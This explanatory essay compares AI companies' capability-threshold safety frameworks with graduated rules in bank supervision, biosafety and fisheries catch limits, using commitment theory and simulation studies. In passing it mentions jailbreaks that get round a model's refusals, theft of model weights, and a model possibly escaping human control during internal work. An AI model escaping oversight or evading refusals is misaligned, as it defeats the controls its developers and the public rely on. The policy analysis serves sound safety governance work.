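# AI safety levels compared with graduated response rules in banking, public health and fisheries

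## Graduated response rules and the question they raise about AI levels

A graduated response rule sets out in advance what someone must do as a measured condition gets worse, starting with modest duties and adding heavier ones. Bank regulators, health authorities and fisheries managers have used such rules for decades. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published schemes that look similar, sorting their systems into levels of dangerous ability and attaching protective measures to each level. The likeness may be only partial. A US bank must generally file a repair plan within 45 days when its capital falls below the required minimum, under the rules in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs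 losses before depositors lose anything. If an AI model reaches the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level's standard.

This brief contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its framework also has a lower level, called High, at which development continues under tighter security and release has to wait for safeguards. Under the bank rule, the FDIC can take over a bank whose capital has almost gone. Both rules therefore end in severe measures, and the comparison depends on whether AI companies have written down earlier measures that they are willing to carry out, or whether they go from ordinary precautions to a halt with little in between. The question is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met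 the top threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity.

### The parts of a rule

Any rule of this kind has five parts, which the bank example illustrates. The measured condition is the bank's capital relative to its assets, which regulators express in several ratios. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that calls for a response when it occurs, such as one of those ratios falling below 8 percent. A level is the band between two triggers, and regulators attach a set of responses to it. The response at the first deficient level includes the repair plan, a bar on paying dividends and a limit on growth.

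The remaining part is the person or body that must act. Under the US statute published on GovInfo, the banking agencies "shall" take prompt corrective action. The bank writes the plan, and the agency checks whether the bank keeps to it. OpenAI fills all the roles itself. Its staff test the model, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation while a committee of the board oversees the process. This matters for what bank supervisors call forbearance, a decision not to apply a prescribed response although its trigger has been met. A regulator that holds back is still bound by statute, while a company that does so departs from its own policy, which it can also rewrite.

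### Two shapes of rule

Under a graduated rule, responses become stricter in several steps, or continuously, as the measured condition worsens. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019) describes restrictions that "become more severe as an institution's capital category declines". An all-or-nothing rule imposes little until one trigger is met, and then requires the activity to stop.

In the invented example below, the condition runs from 100 (healthy) to 0 (the worst case), and permitted activity is a percentage of normal lending for a bank or normal catch for a fishing fleet. The graduated rule has triggers at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and the all-or-nothing rule has a single trigger at 30.

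| Condition | Permitted activity, graduated rule | Permitted activity, all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 40 | 45 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns start and end with the same values, but in between, which rule is stricter depends on the condition. At a condition of 40, the graduated rule has already cut activity by more than half, while the all-or-nothing rule hasn't cut it at all. At 20, the graduated rule still allows some activity, while the all-or-nothing rule allows none.

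If the true condition is close to 30, two honest experts might measure it at 31 and 29. Under the graduated rule, their disagreement changes permitted activity by 25 points, from 45 to 20. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the change is the full 100 points. Under a continuous rule that sets permitted activity equal to the condition, the change is two points. Fisheries managers often use formulas of this kind, called harvest control rules, to set permitted fishing from the estimated size of a fish stock.

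### Three tests

Rules from such different fields can be compared using three tests: whether the response is specified, whether it is affordable, and how large the biggest jump is.

A response counts as specified if it was written down before the trigger was met, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it was carried out. The bank's 45-day deadline easily meets this test, because an outsider can check it against a calendar. So does much of the plan's content, because the bank has to state the capital it will reach in each year of the plan. OpenAI's requirement at the High level is harder to check. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI says its list of example safeguards is an illustration, not a definitive checklist. There is a decent reason for this looseness, since protective techniques for AI are young and a fixed list could soon be out of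 date. But it means an outsider has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is much harder than checking a date.

A manageable response is one that the responsible party can carry out while continuing its main activity. The party still gives something up. A bank gives up revenue, a fishing fleet gives up catch, and an AI company may give up revenue, computing power or time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one), requires roughly 20 percent more computing. A training run can still go ahead with that monitoring, whereas a halted run yields nothing for as long as the halt lasts, and competitors carry on.

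The biggest jump is the largest increase in sacrifice between one step and the next. In the table it is 25 points for the graduated rule and 100 for the all-or-nothing rule. A rule can have many levels and still have a large jump. If five levels permit 100, 99, 98, 97 and 0 percent of normal activity, 97 of the 100 points of sacrifice come at the last step. For AI frameworks the jump can only be estimated roughly, because there is no common unit for a stronger password policy, a delayed release and an abandoned training run, but its order of magnitude is often clear.

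These tests assess whether the responsible party knows what to do at each point and could plausibly bring itself to do it. They don't show that a rule protects anyone, because a response can be precise, cheap and only slightly stricter than the one before it, and still be too weak for the danger.

### What AI companies measure, and what they do about it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. Companies increasingly connect them to other software so they can do long tasks with little supervision. The same skill can help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon. A capability threshold is a specified ability of this kind that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. For biology, OpenAI's High threshold is roughly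 the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has such an ability. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The company runs automated tests first, and chooses beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order what it calls a deep dive, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies with human participants. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

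OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. It makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold by judging all the evidence. A capital ratio is a firmer trigger, but bank regulation also leaves room for judgment, since the FDIC can move a bank down a category if it finds the bank's condition unsafe, regardless of its ratios.

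The safeguards come in two main kinds because they address two sources of harm, which Anthropic (2023) distinguished in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some harm comes from people using a model. Other harm could come from its mere existence, because someone might steal it or it might escape human control during internal work.

Anthropic's running page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for safeguards against misuse. The plan has four layers: control over who gets access, classifiers (AI programs that screen requests and answers as they appear), slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to newly found "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

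Securing a model's weights protects them from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic's plan included granting only temporary access, requiring approval from more than one person, and planting decoy weight files to expose intruders. Because merely possessing a model can be dangerous, a framework might call for halting development instead of just keeping the finished model off the market.

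Companies publish their levels in voluntary safety frameworks, meaning that each company chooses its own triggers and responses. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said that the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a framework based on Critical Capability Levels. Companies change these frameworks often. Anthropic's page lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

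### A name from the laboratory

Anthropic says it modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, lists four levels for laboratories and four matching levels for research animals in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). Precautions at the lowest level may amount to hand-washing and basic protective equipment, while the highest level is for the most dangerous agents.

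Biosafety levels are standing precautions, set according to the work a laboratory does. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the reference manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes itself as advice on safe laboratory work, not as a regulation, and its core principle is risk assessment. A level 3 laboratory is not in more trouble than a level 2 laboratory, and a laboratory does not move up a level because conditions outside get worse. In this respect biosafety levels differ from a pandemic alert scale or the categories for weak banks, despite the similar numbering.

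Anthropic kept part of that meaning. According to a footnote in the 2023 policy, an ASL refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and only colloquially to a model that needs them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) likewise defines its ASL Standards as technical and operational measures. The 2023 scheme was also a response rule because Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety measures. A biosafety manual has little need for such a promise, because a laboratory knows which organism it will handle and can build the right room first.

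Anthropic itself pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were meant for systems nobody had yet built. It therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 at the start and committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. That approach is sensible given how little was known, but it leaves the responses for the higher levels unspecified until shortly before anyone needs them.

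### Which way the measure moves

Bank capital and fish stocks can recover, and restrictions help them do so. A bank that stops paying dividends keeps more of its earnings as capital, and a fleet that catches less leaves more fish to breed. Recovery is then a reason to lift the restrictions. A bank that the FDIC has moved down a category can ask it to reverse the decision when circumstances change. A company that controls an undercapitalized bank must guarantee the bank's repair plan until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, for four quarters in a row.

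AI capability normally only rises. Each generation of models tends to be stronger than the last, and better tools can make an existing model more capable after its release. Safeguards reduce the chance that a capability leads to harm, but they do not reduce the capability itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy did allow a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. In those cases, changes outside the model lower the risk, even though its capability stays the same.

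The measure may also jump. In its summit statement, Anthropic compared new AI models to cars that might each arrive with a dangerous new power that nobody had designed. If a developer's next model skips a whole level, the developer faces the heaviest response without going through the smaller steps first.

An early cut in a fishery's catch can make a later closure unnecessary. An early step in AI cannot lower the capability being measured, so its main use is to get safeguards ready before the next threshold. OpenAI applies this reasoning to models that speed up AI research, saying it should make significant progress on safety and security at the High threshold because it will need the results at Critical. That preparation also affects how long any halt lasts, because a halted AI project has to wait for adequate safeguards, whereas a closed fishery can reopen when the fish return. Anthropic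 warned in 2023 that meeting the requirements of its higher levels might take research breakthroughs.

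## Theory: when several small steps are easier to keep than one drastic step

A company that promises to halt until it has safeguards nobody knows how to build can't know how much it will have to give up. Economists have studied promises like this, mostly by governments, for half a century. They found that even a sensible plan can be one that nobody wants to carry out when the time comes.

### Why good plans go unkept

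*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect any that are built. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government has chosen the best option available at every point and still ended up with the more expensive outcome.

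The paper calls a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given what has already happened, and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. With two periods, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S social welfare. People look ahead, so their first decision, X₁, depends on both policies. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ will set

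∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behaviour, such as the houses people don't build because they expect no levees. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so a government deciding afresh leaves the term out and, unless the term is zero, departs from the best plan. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker may weigh the entire future correctly and still have no reason to keep a promise whose benefit has already passed.

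Their remedy is a rule that binds the policymaker in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a flat rule ("no flood relief, period") with rules that set different responses for different circumstances. A graduated rule is of the second kind, and it can bind as tightly as a flat one.

For an AI developer, unfinished safeguards correspond to the houses on the flood plain. Engineers who expect the leadership to waive a halt have less reason to get the safeguards ready early. If the safeguards are unfinished when the trigger is reached, the halt would be long and expensive, which makes a waiver more likely. Outside the company, a legislator who trusts its promise to halt may put off a law, and by the time the company breaks that promise it may be too late to pass one.

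### The regulator who would rather not close the bank

*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) studies the same problem in bank supervision. Lecture notes in the University of Copenhagen's *Economics of Banking* (2023) describe a version of its game. A bank takes one unit of deposits and puts it into either a safe loan or a risky one, which pays more if it succeeds but less on average. The regulator sees the choice, then closes the bank or lets it invest a second time. The regulator has to cover depositors' losses, and liquidating a bank costs the regulator a further amount C.

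Some banks would return to safe lending after a single gamble. For the regulator, leaving such a bank open is always cheaper than closing it, however small C is, so the bank can gamble once without fear. Other banks would gamble again. Closing one of those after its first gamble is worthwhile only if

C < (1 − p)(1 − 2pρ) / p²,

where p is the probability that a gamble succeeds and ρ is the profit if it does. Take a success rate of 60 percent, a profit of 50 percent and a safe return of 5 percent. The limit on C is then about 0.44. If liquidation costs 0.3, closing the bank costs the regulator 0.70 on average and leaving it open costs 0.75, so it closes the bank. If liquidation costs 0.7, the figures are 1.10 and 1.01, and the regulator waits. The bank has behaved identically in both cases. All that has changed is the price of the response, and the regulator in this game has no cheaper one.

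The harm done by a drastic step can also depend on how many parties are in trouble at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) points out that healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but that there are too few buyers when many fail together. The regulator then prefers a rescue. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make similar investments, so that if they fail, they fail together. Among AI developers the effect is probably the reverse, at least for the companies themselves, because a company that halts alone loses ground to its rivals and would lose less if they all halted.

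*Bank Capital Forbearance* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2019) models a response milder than closure, in which a supervisor asks damaged banks to raise new capital. Complying costs the owners an amount c. If they refuse, they lose c plus the value of control, Δ, when the supervisor forces capital on them, and nothing when it does not. An owner therefore complies only if the probability of intervention is at least c/(c + Δ), which is two-thirds when c is 10 and Δ is 5.

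A supervisor with more to lose from intervening intervenes more often. Its threat to intervene is less credible, so fewer banks comply, and it has to step in more often to limit the damage. Even so, it leaves more banks short of capital than a supervisor with a credible threat would. If it also runs out of money or staff, each bank that refuses makes it safer for others to refuse, and the banks can end up refusing together.

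Martynova and colleagues conclude that capital requirements imposed beforehand can partly substitute for a firm commitment to intervene later, which is a reason to take early steps. But early steps can also be hard to commit to. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (2015) shows this for limits on how much a bank may borrow relative to its capital. A regulator that could bind itself would choose a tighter limit than the one it would want when the time came to apply it, so even an early step can be too strict to keep.

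### When holding back is the better policy

Forbearance isn't always a sign of weakness. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005; journal version 2007) ask what regulation taxpayers and depositors would agree to before anyone knew how things would turn out. In their model, an entrepreneur borrows from a bank for a long project and pledges collateral, such as a house. The project is worth finishing whatever happens to house prices, but the entrepreneur can default, keep the project and lose only the house, so a collapse in house prices leaves the bank unable to collect. Depositors can withdraw early. Taxpayers can't leave, but they must expect at the outset to end up no worse off.

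Taxpayers can insure depositors against a collapse if they receive large enough premiums in good times. When a collapse is unlikely, the premiums cover the cost, so the regulator should let every project run, even once it is certain that taxpayers will have to pay. If a collapse is likely, taxpayers collect premiums too rarely and will agree to insure depositors only if the regulator liquidates some projects.

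In the model, the best time to liquidate depends on how likely the collateral is to collapse. In one example, a project grows by 10 percent in each of two periods, and liquidation recovers the full amount invested. If the collateral has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in each period, the best plan is to leave the project alone after an early collapse and liquidate part of it only if the collapse comes in the final period. If the chance is 50 percent, the best plan is to liquidate about nine-tenths of the project as soon as the collateral collapses. Kocherlakota and Shim suggest on this basis that Japan's regulators, whom many people criticised for keeping weak banks open in the 1990s, may have been following a sound policy.

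This defends forbearance only in a narrow sense. The regulator in the model holds back as planned from the start, rather than setting aside a prescribed response once it becomes unpleasant. The model also leaves out misconduct, since nobody's behaviour causes the shock to house prices. It favours holding back when the bad event is unexpected. AI developers write capability thresholds for abilities they expect their systems to reach, so by loose analogy the model gives them little justification for waiting.

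Shim (2011), in *Dynamic Prudential Regulation*, brings misconduct back into the model. The banker secretly chooses how much risk to take, knows the bank's returns better than the regulator does, and can leave. Liquidation is costly. Shim finds that the regulator can achieve the best feasible outcome with a risk-based insurance premium and a capital rule under which a weak bank faces only a chance of liquidation. In the 2006 working-paper version, Shim contrasts this with the certain closure that US prompt corrective action prescribes, and adds that closing part of a bank can replace random liquidation.

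If closure would cost a banker 100 and the threat of losing 30 is enough to keep the banker honest, certain closure destroys more than is necessary. A 30 percent chance of closure, or the closure of three-tenths of the bank, imposes an expected loss of 30 and does less harm to everyone else. Closing part of the bank is probably more practical, because a regulator who has to close a bank after a random draw will face strong pressure to repeat the draw. Vo (2009), in *Optimality of prompt corrective action in a continuous-time model with recapitalization possibility*, likewise arrives at a premium tied to the bank's level of capital.

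These results are the closest the banking models come to formally supporting graduated rules. They favour prices and penalties that vary with a bank's condition over a fixed penalty of closure. They don't show that four or five steps are the right number, or that officials will carry out small steps more faithfully than large ones.

*The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* (Kasa and Spiegel, 2008) models a bank's condition as the sum of its own effort, a shock that hits every bank, and its private luck. Comparing a bank with the industry average removes the common shock, so the regulator can judge effort more accurately and at less expected cost to taxpayers. The regulator is then lenient in bad years and strict in good ones. The comparison helps because the regulator wants to know whether the bank itself is to blame. That reasoning doesn't support a rule under which an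 AI model needs stronger safeguards only if it is more dangerous than its competitors, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous when other models can do it too.

### Pyramids and commons

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for small steps outside banking. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where inspectors persuade companies to comply. The regulator can then escalate to warning letters, fines, criminal charges and, at the top, revoking a company's licence. An agency that can only revoke licences will hardly ever do so, because the punishment is out of proportion to most offences, and companies know this. An agency with the full range of sanctions can respond to a minor offence with a minor sanction and make clear that harsher ones will follow if the company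 doesn't comply. Persuasion works partly because companies know they could eventually lose their licence.

Elinor Ostrom reached a related conclusion from field evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water, some for centuries. Graduated sanctions were one of eight features she found typical of the institutions that lasted. Other users, or officials answerable to them, tended to set penalties according to the seriousness and context of the offence. An occasional offender who receives a small penalty learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else can see that they aren't fools for obeying. A small penalty also avoids driving out a neighbour who broke a rule in a hard year.

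Both arguments are about punishing people who break rules, but a model can cross a capability threshold without anyone being at fault. The arguments therefore apply more to what should happen to an AI company that skips a step than to what it should do at each level. Small sanctions also do little good if nobody notices the offence. Ostrom's villagers could watch one another at the water gate, but AI companies can't easily see whether a rival has put its own safeguards in place.

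### A worked example

Suppose a party will carry out a response only if the burden of doing so is smaller than the penalty for ignoring it, which might be a fine, a lawsuit, the loss of customers or the resignation of staff. If the penalty is 40, the party will ignore an all-or-nothing rule that demands a single response with a burden of 100. A graduated rule splits the same 100 into four steps.

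| Step | Cost of the step | Carried out if each refusal costs 40? | Total burden so far | Carried out if a single payment of 40 ends the whole rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | Yes | 50 | No |
| 4 | 50 | No | 100 | No |

If the party faces a penalty of 40 points for each step it refuses, it carries out three of the four. The graduated rule therefore secures 50 points of effort, while the all-or-nothing rule secures none. But the graduated rule also breaks, because the party refuses the remaining step, which takes 50 points. Half the effort may provide less than half the protection, since the missing step may be the one that matters most when the danger is greatest.

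The last column is less encouraging, and may be closer to the position of a company that can rewrite its own policy. The burden of each step lasts as long as the rule applies, and the party can escape all of these burdens by accepting a one-time penalty of 40. It therefore compares the penalty with the total burden, and leaves at the third step, when the total reaches 50.

Dividing a response into small steps helps only if the penalty for skipping a step doesn't shrink along with the step. The example assumes that skipping a small step brings the same penalty as skipping a large one. If the penalty is instead always four-fifths of the step's cost, the four penalties are 4, 12, 24 and 40, and the party skips all four steps.

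Early preparation that shortens the eventual halt makes the halt easier to carry out. If the first three steps reduce the loss from the last one from 50 to 35, a party that loses 40 each time it refuses a step will carry out the whole rule.

### The case for a single line

Some people distrust small steps because a small excuse is enough to put one off. A manager who postpones a minor security measure by a month sets a precedent for postponing the next one, and no single postponement looks like the policy's failure. If there is one clear line, everybody can see a breach. In the example, a public breach might cost a company 120 instead of 40. The company would then carry out the single response costing 100 in full, while a graduated rule whose breaches still cost only 40 would fail at its last step. The flood plain example also supports this view, since a plain ban on building there would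 have solved the problem.

Frequent small steps give a party more chances to show whether it keeps its word. Kasa and Spiegel note that regulators who face the same situation repeatedly have a reason to follow through, because they would lose credibility if they didn't. They add that a law provides some commitment even when it has generous exceptions. If a company skips an easy step, others have early warning that it may skip a harder one. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the first evidence of bad faith arrives when the danger is already at its worst. This advantage of small steps depends on someone outside the company being able to check them.

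A clear threshold also has to be based on something people can measure, but AI thresholds leave room for judgment. If crossing the threshold imposes a burden of 100 units, the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to find that the model falls just short. They have less reason to dispute the result if the next step imposes a burden of only 15.

Speed is a harder problem for graduated steps. Suppose a developer puts four steps in place one after another, each taking three months, but a model's abilities pass from the first trigger to the last in six months. The developer reaches the last trigger with only two steps in place, both meant for a milder danger. Waiting can also change what other people do. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, studies how the delay a regulator announces before intervening affects depositors' willingness to withdraw their money.

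When a condition worsens quickly, the usual answer is to let the responsible party skip steps and go straight to the severe response. This is sensible, but it brings back the large jump that gradual steps were supposed to avoid. For models that speed up AI research, OpenAI proposes preparing the later safeguards at the earlier triggers. This helps only if developers can finish the safeguards before the models reach the next trigger, and nobody can determine that from a theory of sanctions.

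### If-then commitments for AI

Holden Karnofsky applied this thinking to AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.) An if-then commitment pairs a capability threshold with the protections that must be in place once a model reaches it. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting such help, and would delay release or further development until it could do so.

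Committing in advance to act if a specific danger appears is appealing largely because developers don't have to slow down for dangers that never arrive. It also lets people who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky sees voluntary commitments as a way to work out the details, which could later inform regulation.

These commitments are easy to sign while the halt is only a possibility, but hard to keep once it is due. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its models will reach a threshold in the next few years, and that the promised halt would cost it 100. When it signs, the expected cost is 10, well below the penalty of 40 for breaking the promise, so the promise looks like a good bargain. If a model then reaches the threshold, halting costs the full 100, and the company would lose less by paying the penalty unless somebody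 has raised it enough, or the company has made the halt cheap enough, to close the gap.

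## Simulation studies: catch limits that fall as fish stocks fall

When a new estimate suggests that a fish stock has shrunk, fisheries managers must decide whether to lower the catch limit. Many decide in advance by adopting a harvest control rule, a formula that sets the limit based on the estimated size of the stock. Researchers have tested such formulas on thousands of simulated fisheries, which is about as close as anyone has come to experimenting on graduated rules. The simulations are informative about fish and faulty measurements, but they can't show whether people will follow a formula, because the computer applies it automatically.

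### From a fish count to a catch limit

Scientists can't count every fish in a stock, so they estimate the total weight of the fish, or biomass, in a stock assessment. This statistical model combines catch records and research surveys with what biologists know about how fast the fish grow, breed and die.

Managers also need a target, and *The impact of data, modeling approaches, and control rules* (Wetzel, 2016) traces the usual one to work from the 1930s. When a fleet thins out a stock, the remaining fish produce more than the stock needs to replace itself, and the fleet can take the surplus year after year. The biomass at which the surplus is largest is called BMSY, and the fishing rate that takes that surplus is called FMSY, after "maximum sustainable yield". Both are hard to estimate, so US managers often use a stand-in, such as a fixed percentage of the biomass the stock would have without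 fishing.

A typical rule has a target fishing rate F\*, an upper trigger T and a lower limit L. If the estimated biomass B is at or above T, the fleet may fish at the full target rate. If B is at or below L, it may not fish at all. In between, the permitted rate F lies on a straight line:

F = F\* × (B − L) / (T − L).

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages federal fisheries off Alaska, uses a version of this for Pacific cod and many other groundfish (fish that live near the bottom). Its trigger is 40 percent of the spawning biomass that scientists would expect without fishing, and its limit is one-twentieth of the trigger. The formula then becomes

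F = F\* × (B/T − 0.05) / 0.95.

At the trigger, the fraction equals 1 and the fleet may fish at the full rate. At half the trigger it is 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent of the full rate, and at one-tenth of the trigger it is 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percent. The catch falls faster than the rate because the fleet takes a smaller share of a smaller stock. If the full rate is 20 percent of the fish each year and the trigger is 100,000 tonnes, the permitted catch is 20,000 tonnes at the trigger, about 4,700 tonnes at half of it, and about 105 tonnes at one-tenth.

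The Pacific Fishery Management Council has accepted the 40–10 rule for fisheries off the US West Coast. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* (Benson, Cooper and Carruthers, 2016) defines the rule as allowing fishing at FMSY when the stock is above 40 percent of its unfished size, and no fishing when it is below 10 percent. *A Concept of Bayesian Regulation in Fisheries Management* describes the rule used by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic. ICES also cuts the fishing rate below target once the spawning stock falls under a trigger, following a line that would reach zero when the stock does. Below a lower limit, it advises no catch unless the stock can recover past that limit in the short term.

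| Estimated stock, as a share of the trigger | North Pacific rule | 40–10 rule | ICES advice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of target rate | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 10%, but normally 0% because the stock is below the limit |

These responses are about as specific as a response can be, since anyone with the stock assessment can work out the limit. Most of them also let boats keep fishing. The limit changes in small steps as long as the stock changes slowly, but a stock can fall a long way between two assessments. Managers sometimes add a sudden cutoff on purpose. The North Pacific rules end directed fishing for Pacific cod, pollock and Atka mackerel, all of which Steller sea lions eat, when the stock falls to 20 percent of its unfished biomass. That is half the trigger level, so the permitted fishing rate drops from 47 percent of the target straight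 to zero.

Slopes are only one option. The National Academies' *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998) describes a fixed exploitation rate, under which the fleet takes the same share of the stock every year, as one of the two most common strategies. *Harvest control rules used in US federal fisheries management* (Smith, 2022) presents a survey of the rules for all 507 stocks and stock groups under US federal management, and sorts them into seven types, including constant, stepped and sloped fishing rates. Chris Free of the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the survey. According to UC Santa Barbara (2022), his team found that managers too often allow the fleet to catch a fixed percentage of a stock whatever its size, and recommended slopes instead. The team based this advice on a review of how the rules work, and the survey didn't measure how each type had performed.

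### Testing a rule on a simulated fishery

Management strategy evaluation uses computer simulations to compare rules for setting catch limits under the same conditions. One program, the operating model, simulates a fish population whose true size the researcher knows. Another draws imperfect samples from it, as a survey vessel would. A stock assessment estimates the population from those samples alone, and the harvest control rule converts the estimate into a catch limit. The simulated fleet then fishes, the population grows or shrinks, and the cycle repeats. After hundreds of runs with different random variation, the researcher can compare how much fish each rule yielded, how much the catch varied from year to year, and how often the stock collapsed.

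Benson and colleagues used this method on six kinds of fish, from mackerel to rockfish. In each simulation, the fleet first fished the stock down to between 6 and 12 percent of its unfished size over 50 years. The simulation then ran for another 90 years, with a new assessment every three years and random errors in how closely the fleet kept to its catch limit. They ran each combination of fish and policy 300 times.

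The benchmark was the US rebuilding plan. As the study describes federal law, managers must rebuild an overfished stock within ten years if it could recover that quickly without any fishing. Otherwise, they have the shortest possible recovery time plus one generation of the fish. The study compared this plan with three alternatives, including the 40–10 rule and a constant fishing rate of 75 percent of FMSY. The researchers then repeated the test with stocks that had fallen only to 20–22 percent of their unfished size.

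The figures below are the percentage of runs in which each alternative rebuilt the stock at least as fast as the US plan.

| Simulated fish | 40–10, stock starts at 6–12% | Constant rate, stock starts at 6–12% | 40–10, stock starts at 20–22% | Constant rate, stock starts at 20–22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackerel | 86 | 51 | 89 | 49 |
| Butterfish | 98 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Snapper | 95 | 25 | 97 | 44 |
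| Porgy | 89 | 56 | 84 | 35 |
| Sole | 96 | 14 | 95 | 46 |
| Rockfish | 78 | 41 | 79 | 31 |

The 40–10 rule looks excellent here, but the columns for the badly depleted stocks aren't really evidence for reducing fishing gradually. At 12 percent of unfished size, the rule permits about 7 percent of the full fishing rate, and below 10 percent it permits no fishing. Those stocks recovered quickly because the rule had closed the fishery or nearly closed it. The runs that started at 20–22 percent are a better test, since the rule then allows between a third and two-fifths of the full rate. The rule still did well in those runs. Its chance of rebuilding the stock within ten years was about equal to the US plan's or higher, and its average catch over those years was larger for every fish except butterfish and sole. But the gaps between the policies were narrower, and many of the runs counted in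 the table were ties.

Over 40 years, average catches were similar under all the policies for most of the fish, because larger stocks later made up for small catches early on. Benson and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't discount the future. It counts a catch in the thirtieth year as much as one in the third, but the later catch is little help to a skipper who has a loan to repay in the third year.

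*Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries*, a study for the council that manages those waters, found the same drawback for summer flounder, which were below their target biomass. (ABC stands for acceptable biological catch, the catch that scientists consider safe.) Sloped rules gave considerably lower catches in the short term than fixed or stepped ones. One sloped rule seemed to balance the managers' aims better than the other sloped rules did, with relatively high catches, little risk of overfishing and less variation.

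### A slope against a small step

In *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021) compared a sloped rule directly with a stepped one. The sloped rule reduces fishing gradually once the spawning stock falls below half of its most productive size. The stepped rule has only two rates, 75 and 70 percent of FMSY. They ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario, covering 2019 to 2040, for the badly depleted Gulf of Maine cod and the plentiful Georges Bank haddock.

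For haddock, the choice between these rules made little difference because the stock stayed above the trigger. For cod, both rules eventually rebuilt the stock when the assessment was accurate, but the stepped rule took longer. The step was very small, from 75 to 70 percent, and a stepped rule with a bigger cut might have matched the sloped one, so this result does not show that sloped rules are better in general.

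The researchers also tested a sloped rule under which the catch could not change by more than 20 percent from one year to the next. Even with this cap, the rule didn't always give the steadiest catches, and it prevented the fleet from taking full advantage of unusually large generations of young fish.

Mazur and colleagues then simulated a doubling of the rate at which cod died of natural causes, while the assessment kept using the old rate. Overfishing occurred under every rule, though it was worse under the stepped one, and the stock didn't recover. The kind of mistake in the assessment affected how often overfishing occurred more than the choice of rule did.

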